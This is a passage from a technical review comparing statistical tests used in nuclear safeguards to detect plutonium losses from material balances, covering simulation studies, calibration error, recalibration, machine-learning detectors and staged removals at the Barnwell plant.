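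The same arithmetic explains the results for alternating losses and gains. If each loss is L and each gain is G, V3B's expected estimate is (L − 2G)/3 in a period with a loss and (2L − G)/3 in a period with a gain. The second is always larger, so the estimated pattern is reversed, and V3B detects the loss only 7% of the time. When a neutral period separates each loss from the next gain, V3B's window no longer includes both, and its detection probability rises to 84%. V5B then has the same problem because its wider window includes the gains on either side of each loss. For both patterns, the triple weight in V5B3 keeps the estimates higher in periods with losses.

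Seifert preferred V5B3 because its detection probability was good for every type of loss pattern and its average was the highest when alternating patterns were excluded, but he considered V1 better if isolated losses predominate. The choice depends heavily on which patterns are counted. With the four alternating patterns included, V1 has the higher average, 82.1% against 81.0% for V5B3. Seifert had introduced the extra weight on the middle period after seeing how badly plain averages handled alternating losses, and he then tested V5B3 on the same kinds of pattern. An inspector worried only about theft might give those patterns little weight, since a thief has no obvious reason to keep returning material.

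Simulation error also makes small differences between versions in the table unreliable. Seifert (1990), in *Application of Near Real Time Accountancy to Nuclear Material Balance Data*, calculates that a probability estimated from 1,000 runs has up to a 5.8% chance of being off by more than three percentage points. The averages are more precise than the individual entries, but the thresholds also come from simulations, and an error in a threshold affects the results for every pattern. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one version is better, though the 70-point gap between V1 and V5B for isolated losses is clearly real.

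Seifert's figures for V5B3 don't support the claim in his abstract that GEMUF's results are very close to the best possible for all the patterns he considered. With his covariance matrix, the best test for a known pattern would detect the isolated losses in periods 4, 8, 12 and 16 with more than 99.9% probability, compared with 71% for V5B3. For the constant loss of 100 kg over all 20 periods, the best test would reach about 30%, compared with 14% for V5B3. Estimating the pattern recovers part of the detection probability lost by not knowing it, and how much it recovers depends on the pattern.

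### The version that inspectors could use

Seifert preferred V5B3 in 1987, but his 1990 report defines GEMUF as V1. A practical advantage of V1 is that its thresholds don't depend on the plant. In the *PROSA Version 4.0 Manual*, Bicking, Golly and colleagues (1991) tell users to calculate the thresholds before a campaign begins. Users enter the false alarm probability, the expected number of balances and the number of simulation runs, but not the covariance matrix. This works for V1 but wouldn't work for V5B3, because averaging neighboring periods makes the statistic's distribution depend on the covariance matrix even when nothing is missing.

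*StatsTests*, Sandia National Laboratories' documentation of the test functions in its current accountancy software, covers the running total, the standardized transformed differences and Page's test, but not GEMUF. A user can still calculate V1 by summing the squares of the standardized transformed differences.

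## Detection probabilities for abrupt and slow losses

An inspector can use a formula to calculate the detection probability of the whole-period test or of GEMUF V1 for a single decision at a fixed date. Tests that allow an alarm after every balance seldom have such a formula, so researchers usually compare them by simulation. They generate many records with measurement errors and a loss of known size and pattern, then count how many trigger an alarm. The results depend heavily on the assumed plant and its measurement errors, so detection probabilities from different studies aren't directly comparable.

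### Losses that start late or stop early

Avenhaus and colleagues compared six tests on the model plant that closes its balance every five working days. The record covers 60 balance periods without recalibration of the instruments, and each test has a total false alarm probability of 5%. No theory identified the worst loss pattern for an inspector who wants both a high detection probability and an early alarm, so they chose nine plausible patterns. The loss occurs in 40 consecutive periods, in two blocks of six periods, or in every fifth period, eight times in all. Each of these three patterns has an early, a middle and a late version.

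Depending on the pattern, a diverter who takes a total of 50 kg of plutonium, or about six significant quantities, removes 1.25 kg in each of the 40 periods, 4.2 kg per period in the blocks, or 6.25 kg every fifth period. The table shows the probability of an alarm by the end of the record for seven of the nine patterns. In every row, the best test for a known pattern reaches 99.9%, the highest value that Avenhaus and colleagues print.

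| Periods with a loss | Running total | Page's test, original differences | Single transformed values | Page's test, transformed differences | Power-one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 11.7% | 9.4% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 79.2% |
| 11–50 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 24.5% | 95.7% | 89.2% |
| 21–60 | 6.0% | 9.4% | 31.1% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 10–15 and 35–40 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| 30–35 and 55–60 | 5.9% | 9.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
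| Every fifth, 1–36 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 55.4% | 99.9% | 89.5% |
| Every fifth, 11–46 | 6.4% | 9.4% | 62.0% | 94.5% | 81.3% |

Both tests on the original differences detect few of the losses. Page's test detects 9.4% whatever the loss pattern, almost the same as the whole-period test would with a total of 50 kg (9.3%). Avenhaus and colleagues had set the allowance in Page's test to zero, so weekly balances do not improve its detection probability here. The running-total test detects even fewer losses when the loss starts late.

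The transformed differences work much better because all nine patterns include periods without a loss, from which the inspector can estimate the calibration error. Testing each transformed value separately is enough to detect the block losses. A loss of 4.2 kg per period builds up in these values until they pass the threshold of 3.33 standard deviations, whereas a loss of 1.25 kg per period never raises their expected value to the threshold. To detect the smaller loss, the inspector has to add up the values, as in Page's test.

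Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that Page's test on the transformed differences is the best of the practical tests for all nine patterns and comes close to the highest achievable detection probability. The results support the ranking, since the power-one test never beats Page's test, whether the total loss is 30, 40 or 50 kg. But Page's test comes close to the highest achievable probability only for the larger losses. If the diverter takes 30 kg in periods 11 to 50, Page's test has a 55% chance of detecting it, compared with 92% for the best possible test, which requires knowing the loss pattern. For 30 kg taken in every fifth period from the eleventh onward, the figures are 49% and 99.9%.

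### A loss in every period

Avenhaus and colleagues also simulated a nearly equal loss in all 60 periods, the pattern that is hardest to detect in theory, and the ranking reversed.

| Test | 50 kg | 500 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-period test | 9.3% | 94.5% |
| Running total | 8.5% | 90.3% |
| Page's test, original differences | 9.3% | 94.4% |
| Single transformed values | 4.9% | 21.9% |
| Page's test, transformed differences | 5.3% | 26.4% |
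| Power-one test | 5.2% | 49.6% |

The whole-period test is the best possible test for this pattern, so no test could detect a 50 kg loss with a probability above 9.3%. The three tests on transformed differences stay at about 5%, their false alarm probability. Page's test on the transformed differences detects 99.8% of 50 kg losses that stop after period 40, but almost none that continue to the end at a slower rate.

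A loss of 500 kg amounts to 8.3 kg every week, slightly more than a significant quantity, and to 3.3% of all the plutonium that entered the plant. An inspector relying only on Page's test on the transformed differences would still miss this diversion about three times in four, because the transformation treats a steady shortfall as a calibration error.

The small chance of detection comes mostly at the beginning. For the single transformed values, the first three balances give about an 18% chance of an alarm, out of 22% for the whole record. Later values carry so little of the loss that most of the remaining alarms would have occurred without it. The power-one test does better than Page's test here, probably because its boundary starts low and widens, while the threshold in Page's test is constant.

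### Whether two tests are enough

Based on these results, Avenhaus and colleagues recommend using two tests together. A test on the cumulative sum of the original differences is meant to detect a loss in every period, and a test on the transformed differences is meant to detect losses that start late, stop or come in bursts. They consider this pair sufficient for most of the patterns they studied.

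In their earlier two-period example, separate checks on the transformed values were also more likely to detect a loss that fell entirely in the second period, while the running total was more likely to detect one that the diverter split evenly between the two.

Running both tests weakens each only slightly. If each gets half of the 5% false alarm probability, the whole-period test's chance of detecting a 500 kg loss falls from 94.5% to 90%, and the threshold for single transformed values over 60 periods rises from 3.33 to about 3.53 standard deviations.

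But the two tests are likely to detect a loss spread over every period only when the total is very large. With a false alarm probability of 2.5%, the whole-period test has an even chance of detecting a loss of about 300 kg. A diverter who takes 50 kg in small equal amounts is practically safe from both tests. The phrase "most patterns" is fair for the patterns listed, but nine out of ten of them leave at least 20 of the 60 periods free of loss, and a diverter who had read the study would choose the tenth.

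### How long the alarm takes

A high detection probability by the end of the record can include alarms that come after all the material has gone. For tests that detect a 50 kg loss with more than 99% probability, Avenhaus and colleagues give the average period in which the alarm occurs:

| Periods with a loss | Single transformed values | Page's test, transformed differences | Power-one test |
|---|---|---|---|
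| 1–40 | – | 49.5 | – |
| 21–60 | – | 31.5 | 34.4 |
| 10–15 and 35–40 | 14.5 | 14.2 | – |
| 20–25 and 45–50 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| 30–35 and 55–60 | 31.6 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| Every fifth, 1–36 | – | 47.2 | – |
| Every fifth, 21–56 | – | 29.5 | 32.4 |

The paper states that an alarm for the block losses comes 10 to 14 periods after the first loss, but its own figures give two to five. A delay of 10 to 14 periods fits the loss in periods 21 to 60 instead. In the block patterns, the diverter has taken roughly 10 to 20 kg by the average time of the alarm. In the slower loss from period 21 onward, the diverter has taken about 14 kg when Page's test signals and 17 kg when the power-one test does.

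When the loss occurs in the first 40 periods, Page's test detects it with a probability of 99.8%, but the average alarm comes in period 49 or 50, almost ten weeks after the diversion ends. The curves for this pattern stay low while the loss continues and rise only when it stops. The alarm therefore comes far too late for the inspector to recover plutonium that could be in a weapon within weeks.

Other researchers also treated detection speed as a separate measure. Markin and Shipley used simulated balances to select the best sequential tests separately for uniform and abrupt losses. Emeigh, Kern and Goldman (1985), in *Sequential Test Procedures for Inventory Differences*, examined detection probability and run length for Page's test and the power-one test, using one unit of a hypothetical uranium conversion process. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a conference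 paper from the German reprocessing company DWK, compares the average run lengths of the common tests for a protracted loss at an industrial-scale plant. It recommends none of them, because no test can be both the most sensitive and the fastest, but discusses how an authority might choose among them.

### GEMUF against Page's test

Avenhaus and colleagues published their comparison before GEMUF existed. Seifert later compared his preferred version of GEMUF, V5B3, with the running total, the power-one test, Page's test on the transformed differences and a "corrected" Page's test, which T. P. Speed and D. Culpin had developed in a 1985 study for the Australian Safeguards Office. For this corrected test, the inspector uses the original differences and their full covariance matrix. After each balance, he calculates the likelihood ratio for a constant loss from each possible starting period until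 now, and keeps the highest. Seifert assumed a loss of 2 kg per period in this test, though he found that the value mattered little.

Seifert's 20 balances of 15 working days span the same 300 days as the earlier study, but the apparent error in his calibration variance reduces the standard deviation of the whole-period total to about 89 kg, instead of 154 kg. The figures below are therefore useful for ranking the tests in his model, but not for comparison with the 60-period results.

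| Total loss and periods | Running total | Power-one test | Page's test | Corrected Page's test | GEMUF V5B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg, periods 1–13 | 16% | 53% | 90% | 7% | 88% |
| 40 kg, periods 8–20 | 8% | 92% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| 40 kg, periods 3–6 and 12–15 | 12% | 26% | 44% | 71% | 96% |
| 40 kg, periods 4, 8, 12 and 16 | 10% | 29% | 26% | 58% | 71% |
| 100 kg, all 20 periods | 30% | 11% | 8% | 13% | 14% |
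| 300 kg, all 20 periods | 96% | 62% | 44% | 73% | 83% |
| Average of ten patterns without gains | 15.7% | 55.0% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 80.9% |

The average includes the 100 kg loss in all periods but not the 300 kg one. V5B3 has the highest average by a wide margin, mainly because it also does well when the other tests fail. The corrected Page's test responds only to the start of a loss. It is excellent when the loss begins after some clean periods and continues to the end, but it detects only 7% of losses that begin in the first period and stop after the thirteenth. V5B3 responds to both the start and the end of a loss. In Seifert's curves for the two early blocks of loss totalling 50 kg, the detection probabilities of V5B3 and the corrected Page's test both pass 50% during the first block. V5B3's probability rises again as soon as that block ends, while the corrected test's does not rise further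 until the second block begins.

In a direct comparison with Page's test and the corrected version, Seifert counts V5B3 as the best in 10 of his 14 patterns. Five of those wins are too small to matter much, with leads of zero to 1.4 percentage points. The other five are clear: the two early blocks, two patterns of isolated losses, and two in which losses alternate with gains.

Page's test might also do better with other settings. Seifert set the allowance k to zero and had not found the best value, although in his trial runs the choice did not seem critical within a certain range. A different k could matter for short blocks, where the sum has to rise quickly.

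Seifert's claim of near-optimal results fails for a loss in every period, at both 100 kg and 300 kg. In both cases the running total performs better than V5B3 and about as well as any test can with his covariance matrix. Even the best result possible with that matrix is too optimistic, since with a standard deviation of 154 kg the best possible test would have only a 62% chance of detecting 300 kg.

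Seifert doubts that any single test is sufficient and recommends GEMUF, the corrected Page's test and the running total of the original differences. Like Avenhaus and colleagues, he keeps the running total to detect a loss that never stops. His curves for this pattern also show that the alarm usually never comes, and that when it does, it comes near the start.

### When the running total loses to single balances

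The running total's advantage for slow losses depends on how the errors in different periods are related. Bowen (1982), in *Evaluation of Simultaneous Testing Procedures for Nuclear Materials Control and Accounting*, studied this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then required plants to test each inventory difference separately. The alternatives were to test the running total, test both and divide the false alarm probability between them, or combine both in a single statistic that accounts for their correlation.

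Bowen simulated ten balance periods with an equal loss in each. He combined nine correlation matrices with 24 loss totals and generated 2,000 records for each combination. When the balances were negatively correlated, every test that included the running total detected slow losses considerably better than testing only the single differences. At a correlation of −0.3 between neighboring balances, testing only the single differences was clearly worse for losses of about 0.5 to 1.8 standard deviations per period. With positive correlations, testing only the single differences worked better, because positive covariances add to the variance of the running total. The two tests that used both the single differences and the running total performed almost identically.

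The comparison is not quite fair, since the tests had different false alarm probabilities over the ten periods. If each check has a 5% false alarm probability, as in Bowen's worked example, ten independent checks of single differences have a 40% probability of producing at least one false alarm. Ten checks of the running total, which overlap, have a probability of about 19%. Part of the apparent advantage of single differences against small losses may therefore come from their higher overall alarm rate.

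Bowen considered positive correlations unrealistic and recommended the combined test as a supplement to the existing requirement. In the Karlsruhe model, all the correlations are positive because calibration errors persist. Bowen had also seen positive values in an attempt to estimate the correlations from five periods of records at a real plant. These correlations were weaker for successive balances than for distant ones. Bowen called this pattern counterintuitive and blamed incomplete records, which meant that some of the material common to several periods could not be removed from the calculation. The records were poor, but the pattern is plausible because persistent calibration errors also produce it in the Karlsruhe model.

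### Tests in current safeguards software

More recent simulations mostly concern short losses. Cipiti and Shoman (2017), in *Updates to Statistical Tests and New Capabilities*, used Sandia National Laboratories' plant simulator to compare three methods at a model pyroprocessing plant, which separates spent fuel in molten salt. The plant handles 100 tonnes a year and closes its material balance every 30 days. In each case with a loss, the diverter takes 8 kg of plutonium. The loss occurs entirely in period 3, over two or three periods starting with period 3, or in two parts, during periods 3–4 and 6–7.

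They tested GEMUF, a pair of Page's tests like the one Jones had proposed, and a control chart for the original differences. The chart signals if one value exceeds three standard deviations, if two out of three exceed two, or if four out of five exceed 1.1. The comparison increased their confidence in the pair of Page's tests, which they now use for most of their analyses. They mention as a drawback that the method is hard to explain to people outside the field.

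Their settings may favor the pair slightly. For abrupt losses, an alarm occurs when a standardized transformed difference exceeds 2.8. They describe this as a false alarm probability of about 1% per year, but for twelve independent monthly balances it is about 3%. More importantly, every loss begins after two periods without loss and affects at most four periods, so the preference for Page's test applies only to losses of that kind.

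### Machine learning compared with Page's test

Shoman and Cipiti (2019), in *Unattended Monitoring and Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility*, compared Page's test with an algorithm that learns normal operation from data. (PUREX is the standard chemical process for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.) They hoped unattended radiation detectors could reduce the need for laboratory analysis of samples, which is slow and expensive. For these first simulations, they used masses from the plant model instead of radiation measurements.

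The detector uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for earlier inputs, to predict the next output measurement from the material that went in. A one-class support vector machine learns which prediction errors are normal and marks the rest as outliers. A few outliers also occur in normal operation, so the alarm depends on how densely they cluster in time.

In its first form, the detector beat Page's test only when a significant quantity disappeared within half a balance period. Shoman and Cipiti traced the poor results for longer losses to systematic error. The network sees only the input data, so it can't know that the output instrument reads slightly high or low, and the mismatch shifts all its prediction errors. They then assumed that the staff cross-calibrate the instruments, so that input and output have the same systematic error. The detection probabilities are:

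| Loss and duration in balance periods | Page's test | Detector, separate calibration | Detector, cross-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 significant quantity, 0.5 | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 significant quantity, 1 | 62% | 27% | 96% |
| 1 significant quantity, 1.5 | 25% | 14% | 87% |
| 1 significant quantity, 2 | 26% | 17% | 74% |
| 2 significant quantities, 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 significant quantities, 2 | 90% | 52% | 100% |

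Machine learning's large advantage in the last column may be partly due to the calibration, which changed only for that method. Shoman and Cipiti leave rerunning Page's test with matching systematic errors to future work. Page's test would probably improve as well, since a calibration error common to input and output largely cancels in a material balance.

The comparison is uneven in other ways too. The detector watched a small part of one balance area, while Page's test covered the whole area. Measurement errors were 1% for the detector and about 0.7% for Page's test. Shoman and Cipiti don't state the false alarm probability of either method. All their percentages are multiples of 1/112, which suggests 112 simulated records per case. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore within the simulation error, but a gap such as 74% against 26% is not.

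None of the losses lasts longer than two balance periods, and even in this range the detection probability for one significant quantity falls as the loss gets slower. A detector of this type must also be trained on a period of normal operation. If a steady loss is already under way during training, the detector will learn it as part of normal operation.

*Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, 2021) continues work on networks that learn without examples of diversion. Supervised learning instead trains on labeled cases with and without a loss. *Detection of Diversion in a Realistic Heat Pipe Microreactor* (Williams, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) applies it to very small reactors, which may operate in large numbers at remote sites that inspectors can't easily visit.

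Cipiti and Shoman considered supervised learning less suitable for detecting diversion because it requires examples of many diversion scenarios, which a real plant can hardly provide. Simulations can supply these examples, but someone has to choose the loss patterns for training, and a diverter can use a pattern outside that set.

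## Why a constant loss resembles a calibration error

At the model reprocessing plant, an input instrument that reads 1% high leaves every balance about 2.5 kg short, and so does a thief who takes 2.5 kg in every balance period. If b is the calibration error per period and m is the amount stolen per period, each inventory difference equals b + m plus random error. An inspector can therefore estimate the sum from the record, but not b and m separately.

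The inspector can separate a constant loss m from a calibration error b only by using prior knowledge of the instruments. In the model plant, b has a standard deviation of 2.57 kg, the square root of the 6.61 kg² variance that all periods share. Suppose the inventory differences average 4 kg over a long record. The inspector knows that b + m is close to 4 kg, but a calibration error that large would occur by chance in about 6% of plants with no theft. More balances would make the 4 kg estimate more precise but would not change the 6%.

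### The smallest detectable loss

The whole-period test shows how much this matters. The sum of n inventory differences has a variance, in kg², of about

8.95 + 0.46n + 6.61n²

The first term comes from the opening and closing inventories of the whole record. The second comes from random errors in the transfers, which partly cancel. The third comes from the calibration error, which is the same in every period, so its total grows in proportion to n and the variance of that total in proportion to n². After 60 periods the three terms are 9, 27 and about 23,800 kg², which gives a standard deviation of 154 kg.

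With a false alarm probability of 5%, a 95% chance of detection requires a total loss of 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing by n gives the loss per period:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × √(8.95/n² + 0.46/n + 6.61)

As the record grows, the first two terms under the root shrink toward zero and the third stays the same. The result falls from 13.2 kg for one period to about 8.5 kg after ten, then hardly changes because it has nearly reached its limit of 3.29 × 2.57 kg. That is 3.4% of the plutonium entering the plant, or about 340 kg in a working year.

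A better test can't get below this limit, because every unbiased estimate of a constant loss includes the calibration error in full. The best test for a constant loss reduces only the first two terms, and after ten periods it lowers the detectable loss from 8.55 to 8.52 kg. Smaller thefts are harder to detect: someone who takes 2 kg per period removes 80 kg in a working year, and the whole-period test has only a 19% chance of detecting the theft.

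Tests on the transformed differences do worse still against such a loss. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, compare the transformation to a bias adjustment. In the model plant, the size of the adjustment follows from a short formula:

share of a steady shortfall attributed to calibration = 6.61 / (6.61 + v)

Here v is the variance that the inspector's estimate of a constant shift would have if all errors were random. It falls from 9.41 kg² after one balance to 0.35 kg² after five. The share therefore rises from 41% after one balance to 73% after two, 95% after five and 98% after nine. As a result, only losses that start, stop or vary remain visible in the transformed series.

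### Run lengths when the error persists

Avenhaus (1987), in *On the Effect of Systematic Errors in Near Real Time Accountancy*, studied how long sequential tests on the transformed differences take to signal, both when the inspector knows the variance of the systematic error and when the inspector doesn't.

For the first inspector, the average run length tends to infinity if the systematic error variance is at least as large as the random error variance. A one-sided test on single values shows how such a condition can arise. Suppose the inspector raises an alarm when a value exceeds s, while an unknown calibration error shifts every value by e. If e is far below zero, an alarm is very unlikely, and the average run length grows roughly as

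exp((s − e)² / 2σ_r²)

where σ_r² is the random error variance. The probability of such an error falls roughly as exp(−e² / 2σ_s²), where σ_s² is the systematic error variance. If σ_s² is at least as large as σ_r², the run length grows faster than the probability falls, and the average over all possible calibration errors is infinite.

The model plant easily meets this condition if the inspector overlooks the systematic error and uses Stewart's original weights. These weights eventually enlarge a constant error 3.67 times, to a standard deviation of 9.4 kg, compared with 2.5 kg for the random part. The test can still signal when the average is infinite because, as with Page's test on the original differences, the average combines plants with quick false alarms and plants where the test runs almost indefinitely without an alarm. With a two-sided test, large errors in either direction soon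 cause false alarms.

Avenhaus found that even when the variance is known, the average run length with a constant loss is no shorter than without one, as one would expect once the inspector has subtracted the steady shortfall. The main exception is a very large loss, such as the 500 kg in the earlier simulations, which can cause an alarm in the first few balances.

Avenhaus concluded that his results cast doubt on the practice of tacitly assuming that systematic errors last forever. Judging the tests realistically requires data on how the variances of these errors change over time.

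### Recalibration

If the staff recalibrate the transfer instruments after every period and each calibration error is independent of the last, the errors partly cancel. The variance of the sum becomes 8.95 + 7.07n, and its standard deviation after 60 periods falls from 154 to 20.8 kg. The table gives the constant loss per period that the whole-period test detects with 95% probability:

| Periods in the record | No recalibration | Recalibration every 10 periods | Recalibration every period |
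|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 kg | 13.2 kg | 13.2 kg |
| 10 | 8.5 kg | 8.5 kg | 2.9 kg |
| 20 | 8.5 kg | 6.0 kg | 2.0 kg |
| 40 | 8.5 kg | 4.3 kg | 1.4 kg |
| 60 | 8.5 kg | 3.5 kg | 1.1 kg |

With recalibration, a longer record helps again. But the total a diverter can take still grows with the length of the record, and 1.1 kg per period adds up to 68 kg over 60 periods. If the diverter spreads a single significant quantity of 8 kg over the whole record, weekly recalibration raises the chance of detection only from 6% to 10%.

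To get the figure of 20.8 kg, Avenhaus and colleagues also had to assume that systematic errors in the inventory measurements are negligible. Those errors cancel only if the staff don't recalibrate the inventory instruments between the opening and closing measurements. If the inventory instruments had a common error of 0.5% that changed every week, the standard deviation of a single balance would rise from 4.0 to 5.1 kg, while that of the 60-period sum would barely change. To detect abrupt losses, the staff would do better to recalibrate only the transfer instruments.

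The new calibration errors must also be independent, and they aren't if the staff use the same reference material each time. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) points out that any systematic error in the reference values remains in the result. If the reference material caused a lasting error of 0.3% in the input measurement, that error alone would keep the detectable loss at about 2.5 kg per period, however often the staff recalibrated.

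### Independent instruments

A second, independently calibrated input instrument would also lower the limit. Averaging two such instruments halves the variance of the input's systematic error and lowers the limit from 8.5 to 6.1 kg per period. Four instruments lower it to 4.5 kg. Even with a perfect input measurement, the systematic errors in the product and waste measurements would leave a limit of 1.8 kg per period, or more than 70 kg a year.

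The difference between the errors of the input and product instruments matters most, because an error common to both largely cancels. The staff could therefore gain a lot by checking the two instruments against each other, provided that they respond the same way to dissolved fuel and to purified plutonium.

IAEA inspectors already provide some independent measurements. They remeasure a random sample of items, calculate the average difference from the operator's figures and extrapolate it to all the items. Bonner and colleagues describe how inspectors can subtract this difference from the operator's balance. This removes the operator's calibration error but adds the inspectors' own, which may be larger because inspectors often use portable radiation detectors. Burr and colleagues describe the errors of these detectors as typically much larger than the operator's. Inspectors can instead weight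 the two sets of measurements by their precision, but the result keeps part of each side's systematic error.

### A baseline without losses

When nothing is missing, m is zero, so an inspector who knows that a period was loss-free can measure the calibration error b directly. Ten such periods in the model plant determine b with a standard deviation of about 0.3 kg. If a constant loss then begins and continues for a long time, knowing b this well lowers the smallest loss detectable with 95% probability from 8.5 kg to roughly 1 kg per period.

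An inspector can learn a calibration error from a long baseline only while the calibration stays the same. Each recalibration replaces the old error with a new one, and the inspector has to start again. Frequent recalibration lets the errors average out but leaves less time to learn any one of them precisely, so an inspector can't fully do both with the same instrument.

The more serious difficulty is establishing that the baseline was free of losses. Suppose the instruments are accurate and a thief has taken 2 kg per period since the first week. After ten periods, the inspector finds an average shortfall of about 2 kg, attributes it to calibration and corrects for it. The thief can then take another 100 kg over the next 50 periods without causing further unexplained shortfalls. A longer baseline only makes the wrong correction more precise. If the theft stops, the corrected record shows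 an apparent gain, but only after the plutonium has been taken.

More elaborate models have the same weakness. In *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, Burr and Hamada call the covariance matrix the key quantity for the probability of detecting a loss. Data from past operation can improve an estimate of the matrix, but in *Change Detection by Monitoring Residuals from Time Series Models*, Burr and Kaufeld note that this requires training data with no loss. Fitting a forecasting model to past balances also requires loss-free data.

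A forecast that keeps adapting can also absorb a loss that begins later. Burr and Kaufeld discuss the exponentially weighted moving average, which they apply to daily counts of tweets in Florida:

new forecast = (1 − λ) × old forecast + λ × latest value

If λ is 0.3 and every value suddenly rises by 1, the forecast errors caused by the rise are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 over the first four days. As the forecast catches up with the change, the chance of detecting it falls.

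The balances alone can't show that a baseline is free of diversion, so the inspector needs separate evidence, such as continuous surveillance during the baseline period or a trial run with a known quantity of plutonium.

### Wrong error sizes

All these calculations assume that the inspector knows the typical size of the errors, but estimates of it can be far off. Burr and colleagues give the example of a gamma-ray method for measuring uranium enrichment. Calculations from the physics of the method put its random error at 1% or less, but comparisons of operators' and inspectors' measurements for drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%.

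Such comparisons also have limits. The usual method for separating the operator's random error from the inspector's assumes that the operator hasn't falsified the data. Systematic error is especially hard to estimate because all measurements in one inspection period share the same error, so each period provides only one example of it. In simulations with five inspection periods of ten paired measurements, Bonner and colleagues found that the estimated size of the operator's systematic error was uncertain by about 50%.

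An error of that size would matter in the model plant. Suppose the inspector sets the 60-period threshold at 254 kg, which is correct if the systematic errors have their assumed size. If they are 50% larger, the false alarm probability rises from 5% to 14%. If they are 50% smaller, false alarms almost disappear, but the test detects a loss of 300 kg with only 72% probability, compared with 99% at the correct threshold.

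The two false alarm probabilities average about 7%, not far from the planned 5%, although neither plant's own probability is close to 5%. This may help explain a result by Burr and Hamada (2014), who applied a pair of Page's tests to standardized transformed differences. The scheme withstood modest errors in the covariance matrix over many idealized plants, but not necessarily at any particular one, so an inspector responsible for one plant can't rely on the average. Burr and Hamada also tried modeling or smoothing the series of inventory differences without the matrix, but this worked less well than using the matrix when it was accurate.

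An inspector can raise the threshold to allow for the uncertainty. Burr and colleagues calculate the necessary increase for comparisons of single items, with errors estimated from three earlier inspection periods of ten pairs each. If the systematic and random errors are equally large, the usual threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations keeps the false alarm probability at or below 5% in only 38% of cases. To be 99% sure of staying within 5%, the inspector needs a threshold of 2.94 standard deviations, or 4.23 if the systematic error is four times as large as the random one. Raising the threshold to allow for poorly known errors lowers the detection probability, even when the estimates happen to be right.

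Bonner and colleagues also simulated how uncertainty about error sizes affects different tests. They used the example of an electrochemical plant with twelve monthly balances and a loss of one standard deviation in each of periods 6 to 9. They varied the size of the random errors by 30% and that of the systematic errors by 50%, both expressed as standard deviations.

| Test | Detection probability, nominal error sizes | 95% range, uncertain error sizes |
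|---|---|---|
| Single original differences | 15% | 9–41% |
| Running total | 50% | 11–92% |
| GEMUF V1 | 57% | 26–97% |
| Page's test, original differences | 76% | 34–100% |
| Single transformed values | 82% | 59–99% |
| Page's test, transformed differences | 100% | 96–100% |

Page's test on the transformed differences is the least sensitive of these tests, which partly answers the question that Avenhaus and colleagues left open. But the example is favorable, because the loss begins after five periods without loss and soon stops, and persistent errors account for only 1% of the variance of a balance.

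For a constant loss, the share of persistent error matters much more. Bonner and colleagues simulated a loss of 0.3 standard deviations of a single balance in each of the twelve periods, using three covariance matrices. When persistent errors account for 1% of the variance, the best possible test detects the loss with a probability of 82%, and Page's test on the transformed differences detects it with a probability of 71%. These probabilities fall to 15% and 9% when the share is 33%, and to 11% and 7% when it is 67%.

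The first drop occurs because the second plant holds 4 kg in process instead of 40 kg, with the same percentage errors. Its material balances are therefore more precise, so 0.3 standard deviations is about 0.03 kg instead of 0.17 kg, while the calibration error in kilograms stays the same. In the third case, the systematic error is twice as large. (The paper gives an inventory of 40 kg for this case too, but the printed matrix fits 4 kg.) With this third matrix, Page's test on the transformed differences still detects the temporary loss in periods 6 to 9 with 83% probability.

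## What the tests have shown on plant data

Most of the detection probabilities so far come from simulated records, in which the measurement errors have exactly the sizes the researchers assume. With a real record, an inspector also has to work out what caused an alarm, which can be a loss, a faulty gauge or a wrong error estimate. The most direct check is to remove material on purpose and see whether the analysts notice.

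### Staged removals at Barnwell

The Barnwell reprocessing plant in South Carolina never went into commercial operation, so its owner, Allied-General Nuclear Services, could use it for experiments. In 1980 the staff circulated natural uranium solution through the section built to purify plutonium, in five runs of about a week each, and took uranium out during three of them. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes how Los Alamos analysts searched for these removals. Their program added up the balances over different stretches of the record and marked every stretch whose total was too high.

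In the third run, everyone knew when the removals would happen. The staff took 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg from a storage tank with nothing flowing through it. The first two removals caused clear alarms, with estimated losses of 6.0 and 3.1 kg. None of the other three caused an alarm on its own.

In the fourth run, the accounting staff did not know when the staged removals would happen. Over 100 hours, the running total for the extraction columns climbed three times, and each climb produced highly significant alarms. Two of the climbs matched the removals. The third came from uranium that had gone into the waste unmeasured. The balances showed that uranium had left the columns, but not whether someone had taken it.

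In the fifth run, the analysts estimated a loss of 24 kg, and the plant's records later showed that the staff had removed 21 kg over about 25 hours. (The paper's list of tests gives 16 hours, but at the stated rate of 0.85 kg an hour, that would be only 14 kg.) The result is impressive, but the loss was slow only in comparison with a sudden removal. According to the flow sheet for a later run, the columns received 6 kg of uranium an hour, so the staff were diverting about a seventh of the flow. The removal also began after a period of normal operation and stopped before the record ended, which makes a loss much easier to detect.

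### An alarm for a gain

The Karlsruhe program PROSA takes a false alarm probability, the series of inventory differences and their covariance matrix as inputs. It calculates the thresholds by simulation and reports the first period in which each test signals. Beedgen applied it to a sixth Barnwell run, from May 1981, using four pulsed columns as the balance area. Pulses keep the liquids in these columns moving, which makes their contents hard to measure. He divided 95 hours of fairly steady operation into 19 five-hour balances.

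The operator's figures for the error of a column inventory ranged from 20% to 76%. Beedgen chose 20% each for the random and systematic errors. With a false alarm probability of 5% for each test, the running total, GEMUF and Page's test raised no alarm, but the power-one test signaled in period 8.

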